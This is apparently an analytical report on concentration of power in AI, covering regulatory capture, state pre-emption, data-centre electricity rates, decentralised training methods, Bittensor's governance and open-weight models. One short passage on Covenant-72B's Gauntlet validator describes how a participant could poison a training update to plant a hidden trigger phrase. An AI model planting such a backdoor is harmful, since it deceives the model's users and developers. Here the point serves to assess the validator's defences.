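Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would hurt small companies most. If 20 states passed laws that each cost a company $250,000 a year to follow, a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would spend $5 million, half its revenue, on compliance. The argument is weaker against laws like SB 53, which don't apply to such companies. A single national standard could address the same concern, but the House text did not include one.

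The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to prepare national legislation that would override them. The order itself does not repeal any state law.

The evidence of intent is much stronger here than for SB 53, since OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules and super PACs were openly campaigning against them. If state safety laws serve the public, overriding them without a replacement would also shift policy away from the public interest. But the Senate vote prevented the shift that the House wanted, and officials such as Sacks may have favoured pre-emption whatever the companies said. This is a clear attempt at corrosive capture, but weaker evidence that the industry controls the result.

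### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute, did not sign.

The safety commitments that six AI companies signed with Trump are voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies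 also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining unauthorised access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. At the same meeting, he backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The timetable partly supports that reading. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due to follow in January. The companies will therefore choose auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors may examine.

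An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason not to upset it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would probably gain from stricter rules about who can do the work, but the problem is real. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI auditing has no equivalent. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the industry already had "a bit of indirect influence" on AI auditors, who attend and speak at some of the same events.

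Whether the Accord counts as capture depends on what would have happened without it. It is stronger than having no federal oversight, but much weaker than a law that required audits and let the government punish failures. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, an accuser would have to show that officials were ready to impose something stronger and that the companies talked them out of it. If the White House makes the Accord binding, a useful sign will be whether the companies support legal penalties for breaking their existing promises.

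### Utility commissions

The state commissions that regulate electricity prices are a separate case because they regulate the utility, and the data centre is the utility's customer. Both companies gain if the commission approves new power stations quickly. Households pay any costs left uncovered, but each loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School examined nearly 50 proceedings about data-centre rates for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). They found that utilities often negotiate special contracts with data centres and ask commissions to keep the terms confidential. Martin and Peskoe were sceptical of utilities' assurances that other customers would not pay the data centres' costs.

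Utilities reply that a discount can help everyone. Suppose a data centre's share of a utility's total costs would be $100 million a year, but serving it adds only $70 million because the utility already owns some of the lines and power stations. A contract at $85 million looks like a $15 million subsidy. But if the data centre would otherwise have gone to another state, the contract brings in $15 million more than the added cost, and other customers can pay less. If serving it adds $95 million instead, other customers lose $10 million. Outsiders cannot check which is true when the contracts are confidential.

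The evidence on whether data centres raise household electricity bills is mixed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024, but most of that growth came before the largest AI data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their share under existing rates, but warned that future growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Utility commissions can still protect households by refusing to let utilities charge them for imprudent investments, although PYMNTS notes that uncertain forecasts of AI demand make it hard to judge which investments are prudent.

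In 2021 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to Samuel Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of the state's utility commission, in return for help with its priorities, including a subsidy for nuclear plants. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died before his trial. The case did not involve data centres, but few others have such direct evidence of intent. In July 2025 the same commission ordered new data centres served by another utility, AEP Ohio, to pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Technology companies had opposed the rule. Past corruption at a commission is therefore not enough to show that it favours data centres today.

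### Telling capture from persuasion

Approval from the industry is weak evidence of capture. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, but so did Mark Warner, a senior Democratic senator, though he also had criticisms. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, there is also no agreed measure of capture, and few qualified people could apply one without bias.

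A piece of evidence is useful only if it is more likely to appear when capture has happened than when it hasn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if captured) / P(evidence if not captured)

Investigators learn more about whether a rule is captured from one candid internal document than from another year of lobbying totals, because companies lobby on almost every rule that affects them. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a rule is captured. If lobbying occurs in 95% of captured cases and 90% of others, finding it would raise that estimate only to 21%. If an internal memo proposing to use the rule against rivals turns up in 20% of captured cases and 1% of others, finding one would raise the estimate from 20% to 83%.

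Comparing drafts can also show whether a bill's text changed after a private meeting. If it did, its drafters can say who proposed the new wording and why. A good reason suggests persuasion rather than capture if independent experts accept it, especially experts with no industry funding. An exemption that fits one company and has no public justification is more suspicious.

A company reveals little about its sincerity by supporting a rule it already follows, but it would reveal much more by continuing to support the rule after losing customers because of it. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so a record of what their lobbyists asked for would be especially valuable.

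## Can large models be trained without large data centres?

Rules are one way to limit concentrated control of compute. Another is to make large data centres less necessary, by training models on many smaller groups of chips that communicate over the internet. Small companies and volunteers have trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way, but with only about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. Slow connections used to be the main obstacle, but engineers have found ways around much of that problem, and gathering enough chips is now the bigger obstacle.

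### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide training, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model. At each step, a group processes its own share of the data and computes a gradient, which gives the adjustment for each parameter. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until it receives the average.

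The gradient is about as large as the model itself. With 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes up 200 gigabytes (GB). A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 0.125 GB a second, so one exchange takes

200 / 0.125 = 1,600 seconds

or almost 27 minutes. DeepSeek V3 needed roughly 235,000 steps, and a run of that length would spend 12 years exchanging gradients. If the groups exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the average falls to 3.2 seconds per step, or about nine days over the whole run.

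The example leaves out several things. The usual averaging method moves about twice the gradient's size over each participant's link. Real connections have delays and uneven speeds. The groups would also still have to stop for 27 minutes after every 500 steps, unless they could keep training during the exchange. Exchanging less often changes the training, because copies that train separately drift apart. Typical home upload speeds are about 60 megabits per second, much slower than 1 gigabit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek V3.

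Inside a data centre, servers exchange tens of gigabytes a second, and chips in the same server exchange hundreds. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that training methods also assume identical chips that rarely fail, because one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The owner of a data centre can replace a chip and restart from a saved copy of the model. A network that loses volunteers every few minutes would spend most of its time restarting.

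### Exchanging updates less often

Several of the largest internet training runs build on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo*. It works in rounds:

1. Every worker, meaning a group of well-connected chips, starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each worker trains its copy for H steps, typically 500, without contacting the others.
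3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The workers average these differences.
4. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model.
5. Every worker receives the updated model, and the next round begins.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θᵢ is worker i's model at the end, the average difference across k workers is

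Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers finish with 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so their average, Δ, is 0.07, and simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it falls below 0.93. Simple averaging produced noticeably worse models in DeepMind's experiments.

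With eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data, while communicating 500 times less. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. When the workers exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had just 400 million parameters, and the main test started from a model that had already been trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps.

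Later measurements were less favourable. Epoch AI reports that going from one worker to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. A company paying for every chip would not accept that, though a network of volunteers with idle chips might.

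### Smaller messages and split models

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduces the remaining traffic. Workers exchange one part of the model at a time, so the connection never has to carry everything at once. They continue training while an update is in transit and merge it when it arrives. They also round each number to four bits, which would shrink the 200 GB in the example to 50 GB. In a simulation of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, workers spent 95% of their time computing with connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

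The Covenant-72B run, led by the company Covenant AI, compressed its updates much further. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each, using two bits for each number and 12 for its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). This averages 0.22 bits per parameter. In the 100-billion-parameter example, one participant's update would shrink to 2.7 GB and take 22 seconds to send, although everyone would also have to download the other participants' updates. Participants saved whatever they hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round's update, so small but persistent changes eventually got through. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating.

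These methods still require every participant to hold the whole model. Participants in Covenant-72B were therefore each expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. A machine does its part of the calculation and passes the results to a machine that holds the next layers.

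Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, used this approach to train Pluralis-8B on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. It divided the model into seven stages and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. The approach suits large models because doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the calculation but only doubles the data passed between machines. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the same point about pipelines and proposes a way to stop any participant from assembling the full set of parameters. If that works, contributors could sell access to a model that none of them could copy.

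### Unreliable and dishonest participants

During the 40 days of the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The software routed work around missing machines and gave more of it to faster machines. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an averaging round. Per unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s would have.

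Participants can also cheat, especially if they earn money for taking part. They might submit random numbers or copy someone else's update. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training of Covenant-72B, so the project used a scoring system called Gauntlet. In each round, a validator samples the submitted updates and measures how much each one improves the model's predictions on a small batch of text. It also checks whether the update helps more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. If it doesn't, the participant has probably copied an update or skipped the work, and gets a negative score. The validator then chooses which updates to include, and the software scales down unusually large ones so that no single participant can dominate the result.

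Gauntlet is good at catching lazy participants because their useless updates don't improve the model's predictions. It would probably be worse at catching sabotage. An attacker could submit an update that improves predictions on ordinary text but also trains the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears, and a test on a small batch of text would be unlikely to include that phrase.

### What internet training has produced

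The table compares the main internet runs with three models that single organisations trained in data centres. Its operation counts are estimates based on the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
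| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Over the internet | 10bn | 1.0tn | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, approved in advance | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Over the internet | 40bn | 1.2tn | 3 × 10²³ | Approved in advance, number not given | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Over the internet | 72bn | 1.1tn | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at a time | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | Over the internet | 8.6bn | 0.5tn | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines | not given |
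| LLaMA-2-7B (Meta) | In a data centre | 7bn | 2.0tn | 8 × 10²² | One company | 41.7% |
| K2 (LLM360) | In a data centre | 65bn | 1.4tn | 5 × 10²³ | One project | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | In a data centre | 70bn | 2.0tn | 8 × 10²³ | One company | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B slightly outscored LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, but did worse on some common-sense tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant AI had access to better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues found that Consilience scored no better than guessing, but they tested an early version while the project was still under way. Pluralis-8B is a small model, but it gives cleaner evidence. Its error during training stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre.

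None of these models competes with frontier models. Clark describes Covenant-72B in *ImportAI 449* as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the ratio at the end of 2026 is closer to 10,000.

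The difference in hardware is just as large. Training Covenant-72B used 160 B200s at a time, eight for each of 20 participants, which is equivalent to about 360 H100s. The Colossus 1 data centre has a capacity equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

### Can decentralised runs catch up?

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical barrier prevents volunteers from training large models, even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre. Epoch AI largely agrees. It estimates that better compression and overlapping communication with computation would let a network like INTELLECT-1's handle about 250 times as much compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is still only about a thirtieth of what Grok 4 used, but faster connections and splitting the model across machines could raise the limit further.

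Epoch AI is less optimistic about finding the hardware. It estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If the frontier is G times ahead and both trends continue, the number of years needed to close the gap is

ln(G) / ln(20/5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half, or mid-2031, and doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade. Both estimates assume that decentralised runs can keep growing 20-fold a year from a much larger base. At that rate, a decentralised run at the end of 2026 would use around 10²⁵ operations, far more than any in the table.

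Epoch AI used earlier volunteer networks to estimate how large these projects could become. Folding@home, which borrowed people's computers to simulate proteins, could have supported a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at its peak. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware would pay for a site of about a gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold and keep growing rapidly for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so growth would have to slow before such networks reached the frontier.

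Bitcoin attracted that much hardware because miners earn money. A training network has to offer similar rewards, and its contributors could rent their chips to an AI company instead. A frontier developer that can rent a data centre also has little reason to pay a network that gets less training out of each chip.

### One company training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by one large company across several of its own sites. The second spreads compute across locations but leaves ownership and decision rights with the same company.

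It is also much easier, because a company can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity near an existing gas power plant, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them. A signal would cover that distance in only 24 milliseconds. The sites could exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, and a run that takes 100 days at a single site would take at most 105. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

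The proposal covers only the links between sites and assumes that the company has solved coordination within each site. That is a large assumption for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, moving data between and within chips makes runs above 2 × 10²⁸ operations inefficient if they have to finish in three months.

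Companies have already split training between sites on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single sites until they ran out of places with enough electricity, and some may have reached that point. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link regions.

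Google has also adapted DiLoCo to its own needs. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train at their own pace while a central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready. If one group fails, the rest continue. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues without the failed chips. Models of up to 9 billion parameters were about as good as those trained the ordinary way. The method can also mix old and new chips and borrow idle ones for a few hours.

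Low-communication training could strengthen the companies that already own the most compute. A hyperscaler that can't get 5 gigawatts at one site could combine ten smaller grid connections, but a start-up with one small site would benefit only if others shared their chips with it.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant machines than ordinary training. Most of the work consists of generating attempts at problems, which separate machines can do without communicating with one another. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 40 kilobytes. The machines also need updated copies of the model. A copy of a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes, which takes almost nine minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second, but the machines can keep working with a version that is a few updates old while the new one arrives.

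Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, and more than 800 nodes (single computers or small clusters) took part. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, so about 80% of the work needed no fast links. However, the run began with QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect then trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster. The cluster may have been more convenient, but the choice suggests that decentralised reinforcement learning was not yet the better option, even for a company committed to it.

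Inference needs the least communication, because different users' requests are independent. If a model's developer has published the weights, anyone with a server large enough to hold the model can run it without contacting other servers. People with smaller machines can divide a model between them. BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers each load part of a model of up to 405 billion parameters, but every new token must pass through all the parts in order. Petals generates up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a 600-token answer takes at least 100 seconds. That is tolerable for a chatbot but too slow for an agent that must read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens.

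OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference in 2025, so decentralising inference alone could move a large amount of work out of the biggest data centres. But it would not give the people running the models any say in how developers train the next ones.

### Who controls a decentralised network?

A network's chips can be spread across many owners and places while a few people keep the right to make decisions. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for computing and other AI work. Bittensor has many "subnets", each with its own task, and Covenant AI ran the one for training.

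Covenant-72B's training run averaged 17 participants per round. If they were all independent and contributed equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be about 590, far below the level that American agencies consider highly concentrated. But the blockchain records accounts, and one person can hold several. If one owner had held eight of the 17, the index would have been about 2,500. Participants may also have rented their chips from cloud companies, in which case ownership of the chips was less spread out than the number of participants suggests. All participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service.

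In Bittensor, money is more concentrated than participation. Validators score other people's work, and their influence depends on their stake, the tokens they and their supporters have locked up. In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Lui and Sun examined blockchain records from 64 subnets and found that stake and rewards were both considerably concentrated, and that rewards depended far more on stake than on the quality of the work.

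The right to change Bittensor's software is even more concentrated, since three people jointly hold the keys for approving upgrades. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, called this arrangement "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over the group and of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's reply that he cannot suspend those payments.

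Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* describes a website where whistleblowers alleged that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled. The accusers are in a dispute with him, and founders often write most of a young project's software. But three people can change the rules for everyone else, even if Steeves is right about the payments.

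Pluralis-8B also depended on its organiser. Every machine needed permission to join from a single program, the Authorizer, which also assigned it a part of the model to train. Pluralis's own servers monitored the run and saved copies of its progress. Avraham and colleagues note that people could train a model with the basic software, without these services. But someone has to keep malicious machines out of a public run, and whoever does that can also exclude honest ones.

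Participants can leave a network more easily than a developer can leave a data centre it has rented for years. Covenant AI kept its team and said it would continue decentralised training elsewhere. But its departure also hurt Bittensor contributors who had no part in the dispute, because TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, which reduced the value of payments across the network.

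## Do open model weights spread power?

A developer can publish a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, for anyone to download, run and modify. Publishing them lets users decide what their own copies do, but it doesn't change who owns the chips, and the developer still decides whether to publish the next version. The best open models are also several months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through an app or programming interface.

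### Degrees of openness

The word "open" covers several kinds of release. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a range from fully open-source models, whose developers release the code, training data and weights, to models whose developers release the weights but not all of the code and training data.

| What the developer provides | What it lets a user do |
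|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on any suitable hardware and change it with further training |
| Code for running the model | Run it without having to reconstruct its design |
| Training data | Look for copyrighted, biased or planted material, or train another model on it |
| Training recipe (code, settings and the order of the stages) | Repeat or improve the training, given enough compute |
| Licence | Use, change and resell the model legally, within its terms |

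Most leading open models come with weights and the code to run them, but not the training data. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that such a release can leave a model's data and development history opaque. Users can change the model, but they can't fully check how it came to behave as it does.

Open models also differ in their licences. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open model, in July 2026. Under a new clause in its licence (quoted in Willison, 2026), any company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff would not need this agreement, but a large cloud company that sells access to models would. A post on the technology blog Interconnected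 describes the clause as an understandable attempt to recover the cost of training while keeping the weights open.

### What a downloader gains

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. It could adapt the models without asking Alibaba, and its customers' messages don't have to pass through Alibaba's servers.

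Alibaba also can't switch those copies off. Microsoft could suspend Nayara Energy's email because the service ran on Microsoft's systems, but a company that runs its own copy of a model on its own chips doesn't depend on an outside provider. If it rents the chips, the cloud company can still cut it off.

The computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that some models might "phone home" with users' data. Weights are numbers and can't open a network connection by themselves, but the software that runs them can, as can an agent with internet access. Running a model on a closed network removes most of this risk.

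### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were four months behind the frontier, on average, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It then found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and measured the lag from that date.

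This is a lenient test. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, with 153.5. Their uncertainty intervals overlap, so the two models may still count as level under the lenient test.

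The gap looks larger when measured in points. The best open model trailed by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the lag may be too low, partly for this reason and partly because closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models.

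Estimates also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months in August. A simpler method is to count the months since the first closed model with the same score. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gets only 3.4 months this way for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, but the best closed model at the time scored 60.

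A reasonable central estimate is that open models trail the best closed models by about six months. That delay matters little to a company that summarises support calls, but a great deal to one that has to find flaws in its software before attackers do. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and the newer GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

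### Who uses open models?

Chinese open models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers had another 33%, according to Akimitsu. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 5,400 by country, compared with about 1,150 when he counts by company. Use is spread across many firms, but nearly all of it goes to firms in China and the United States.

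OpenRouter's customers probably look for low prices, so they may not be typical of the whole market. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the platform carried 5% of the world's AI use and Chinese open models had 10% of the rest. Their overall share would then be about 13%, compared with 66% on OpenRouter.

The platform's data also leave out companies that run models privately, as Airbnb does, so they understate some use of open models while exaggerating their overall share. Spending figures leave out the same companies, which pay the developer nothing.

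Downloads are another imperfect measure, because a model downloaded once may be used millions of times or never. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. A ranking of quality fits the same pattern, with the best American open model in tenth place, behind six Chinese ones.

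### The cost of running a large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them divided into 896 "experts". It uses only 16 experts for each token, which saves computation, but the whole model has to be in memory. It barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, which makes software for running models.

Runpod, a cloud company, charges $71.92 an hour for such an eight-chip server, or about $630,000 a year if it runs continuously. Runpod recommends this server for testing and light internal use. Another cloud company, Hyperstack, ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips in July 2026 at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Moonshot advises using at least 64 chips for a full service, which would cost about $5 million a year at Runpod's price per chip.

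The cost of each answer depends heavily on how busy the server is. If h is the hourly price, r the number of tokens it generates per second when busy, and u the fraction of the time it is busy, a million tokens cost

10⁶ × h / (3,600 × r × u)

Suppose the eight-chip server handles 16 conversations at once and generates 50 tokens a second in each, or 800 in total. A million tokens then cost $25 if the server is always busy and $250 if it is busy a tenth of the time. A host with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy, while a small company with its own server often can't. Open weights therefore don't remove economies of scale in inference.

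Most users will find it cheaper to buy access from a host. On the day of K3's release, Willison counted seven companies selling it through OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million input tokens. At that rate, the hourly price of Runpod's server would buy 24 million input tokens. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries would need about 21 million an hour if each case were 2,000 tokens long, so a company of that size might pay about the same to rent its own server, provided the server could keep up. Customers can choose among the seven hosts, which they often can't do with a closed model. Competition could explain why most of the hosts charge the same price, but Moonshot's licence terms might also discourage them from charging less.

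A hospital group, a city government or a medium-sized company could afford $630,000 a year and would avoid the far greater cost of developing a model, but households and most university laboratories could not afford it. Smaller models widen access further. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

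### If capability comes from inference

A developer can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. K3 always reasons before it answers. If capability comes increasingly from this extra computation, two organisations with identical weights but different amounts of compute can get very different results.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

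1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with 100. Someone who can pay for 100 attempts effectively has a much better model. The advantage is smaller if no program can check the answers, or if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

Compute owners gain most from work that runs continuously. Hyperstack needed 32 H100s for one installation of K3. Judged by chip speed alone, the computing capacity OpenAI was using in December 2025 could run roughly 54,000 such installations. A small organisation can often rent what it needs for a single important problem. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, 100 attempts cost $250 at $25 per million tokens. Open weights would therefore let many people solve hard problems occasionally, but only those who own large fleets of chips, or can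 afford to rent them, could do so continuously.

### Does openness weaken the largest companies?

In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West argue that openness can make AI more transparent and easier to reuse without making the industry less concentrated. Users of an open model still need chips, data and skilled staff, and a few companies control much of the supply. Openness can even strengthen those companies, because outsiders improve their software for free and build on their tools, such as PyTorch, which Meta created. Many of them then rent computing capacity from the big cloud providers. Companies can also argue for lighter regulation by describing their systems as open.

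Goldstein and Salib emphasise the effect on developers. Companies that quickly match each advance and release their model weights turn that advance into a commodity and pass the savings on to users. They also help new companies enter the market. For example, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot instead of paying to train one from scratch.

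The two arguments apply to different parts of the supply chain. Suppose a customer values a closed model's work at v₁ and an open model's at v₂, and a host charges h to run the open one. The closed developer can charge at most

h + (v₁ − v₂)

If a closed model's work on a task is worth $10, and an open model's work is worth $8 and costs $1 to host, the closed developer can't charge more than $3. Without the open model, it could charge almost $10. But if scarce chips raise the hosting cost to $3, the closed developer can charge up to $5, and customers of the open model also pay $2 more. So open models limit what a developer can charge for a slightly better model, but not what chip owners can charge everyone.

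Developers can also stop publishing their weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), by Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie, uses a two-period theoretical model to study openness as a business decision. An established developer chooses how open to make its AI model, a second company builds products on it, and a new developer tries to enter the market. The more open the AI model is, the more the entrant learns from it. Openness also attracts more use in the first period, which makes the AI model cheaper to adapt in the second. Xu and colleagues call this effect a data flywheel.

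The established developer prefers to be more open when the flywheel is weak or very strong. It prefers to be more closed when the flywheel is moderately strong, because it then gains more from slowing the entrant down. Forcing it to be open can backfire by reducing its investment. The theory doesn't establish how strong the flywheel is for any real company, but it explains why a developer might publish one model and withhold the next without changing its principles.

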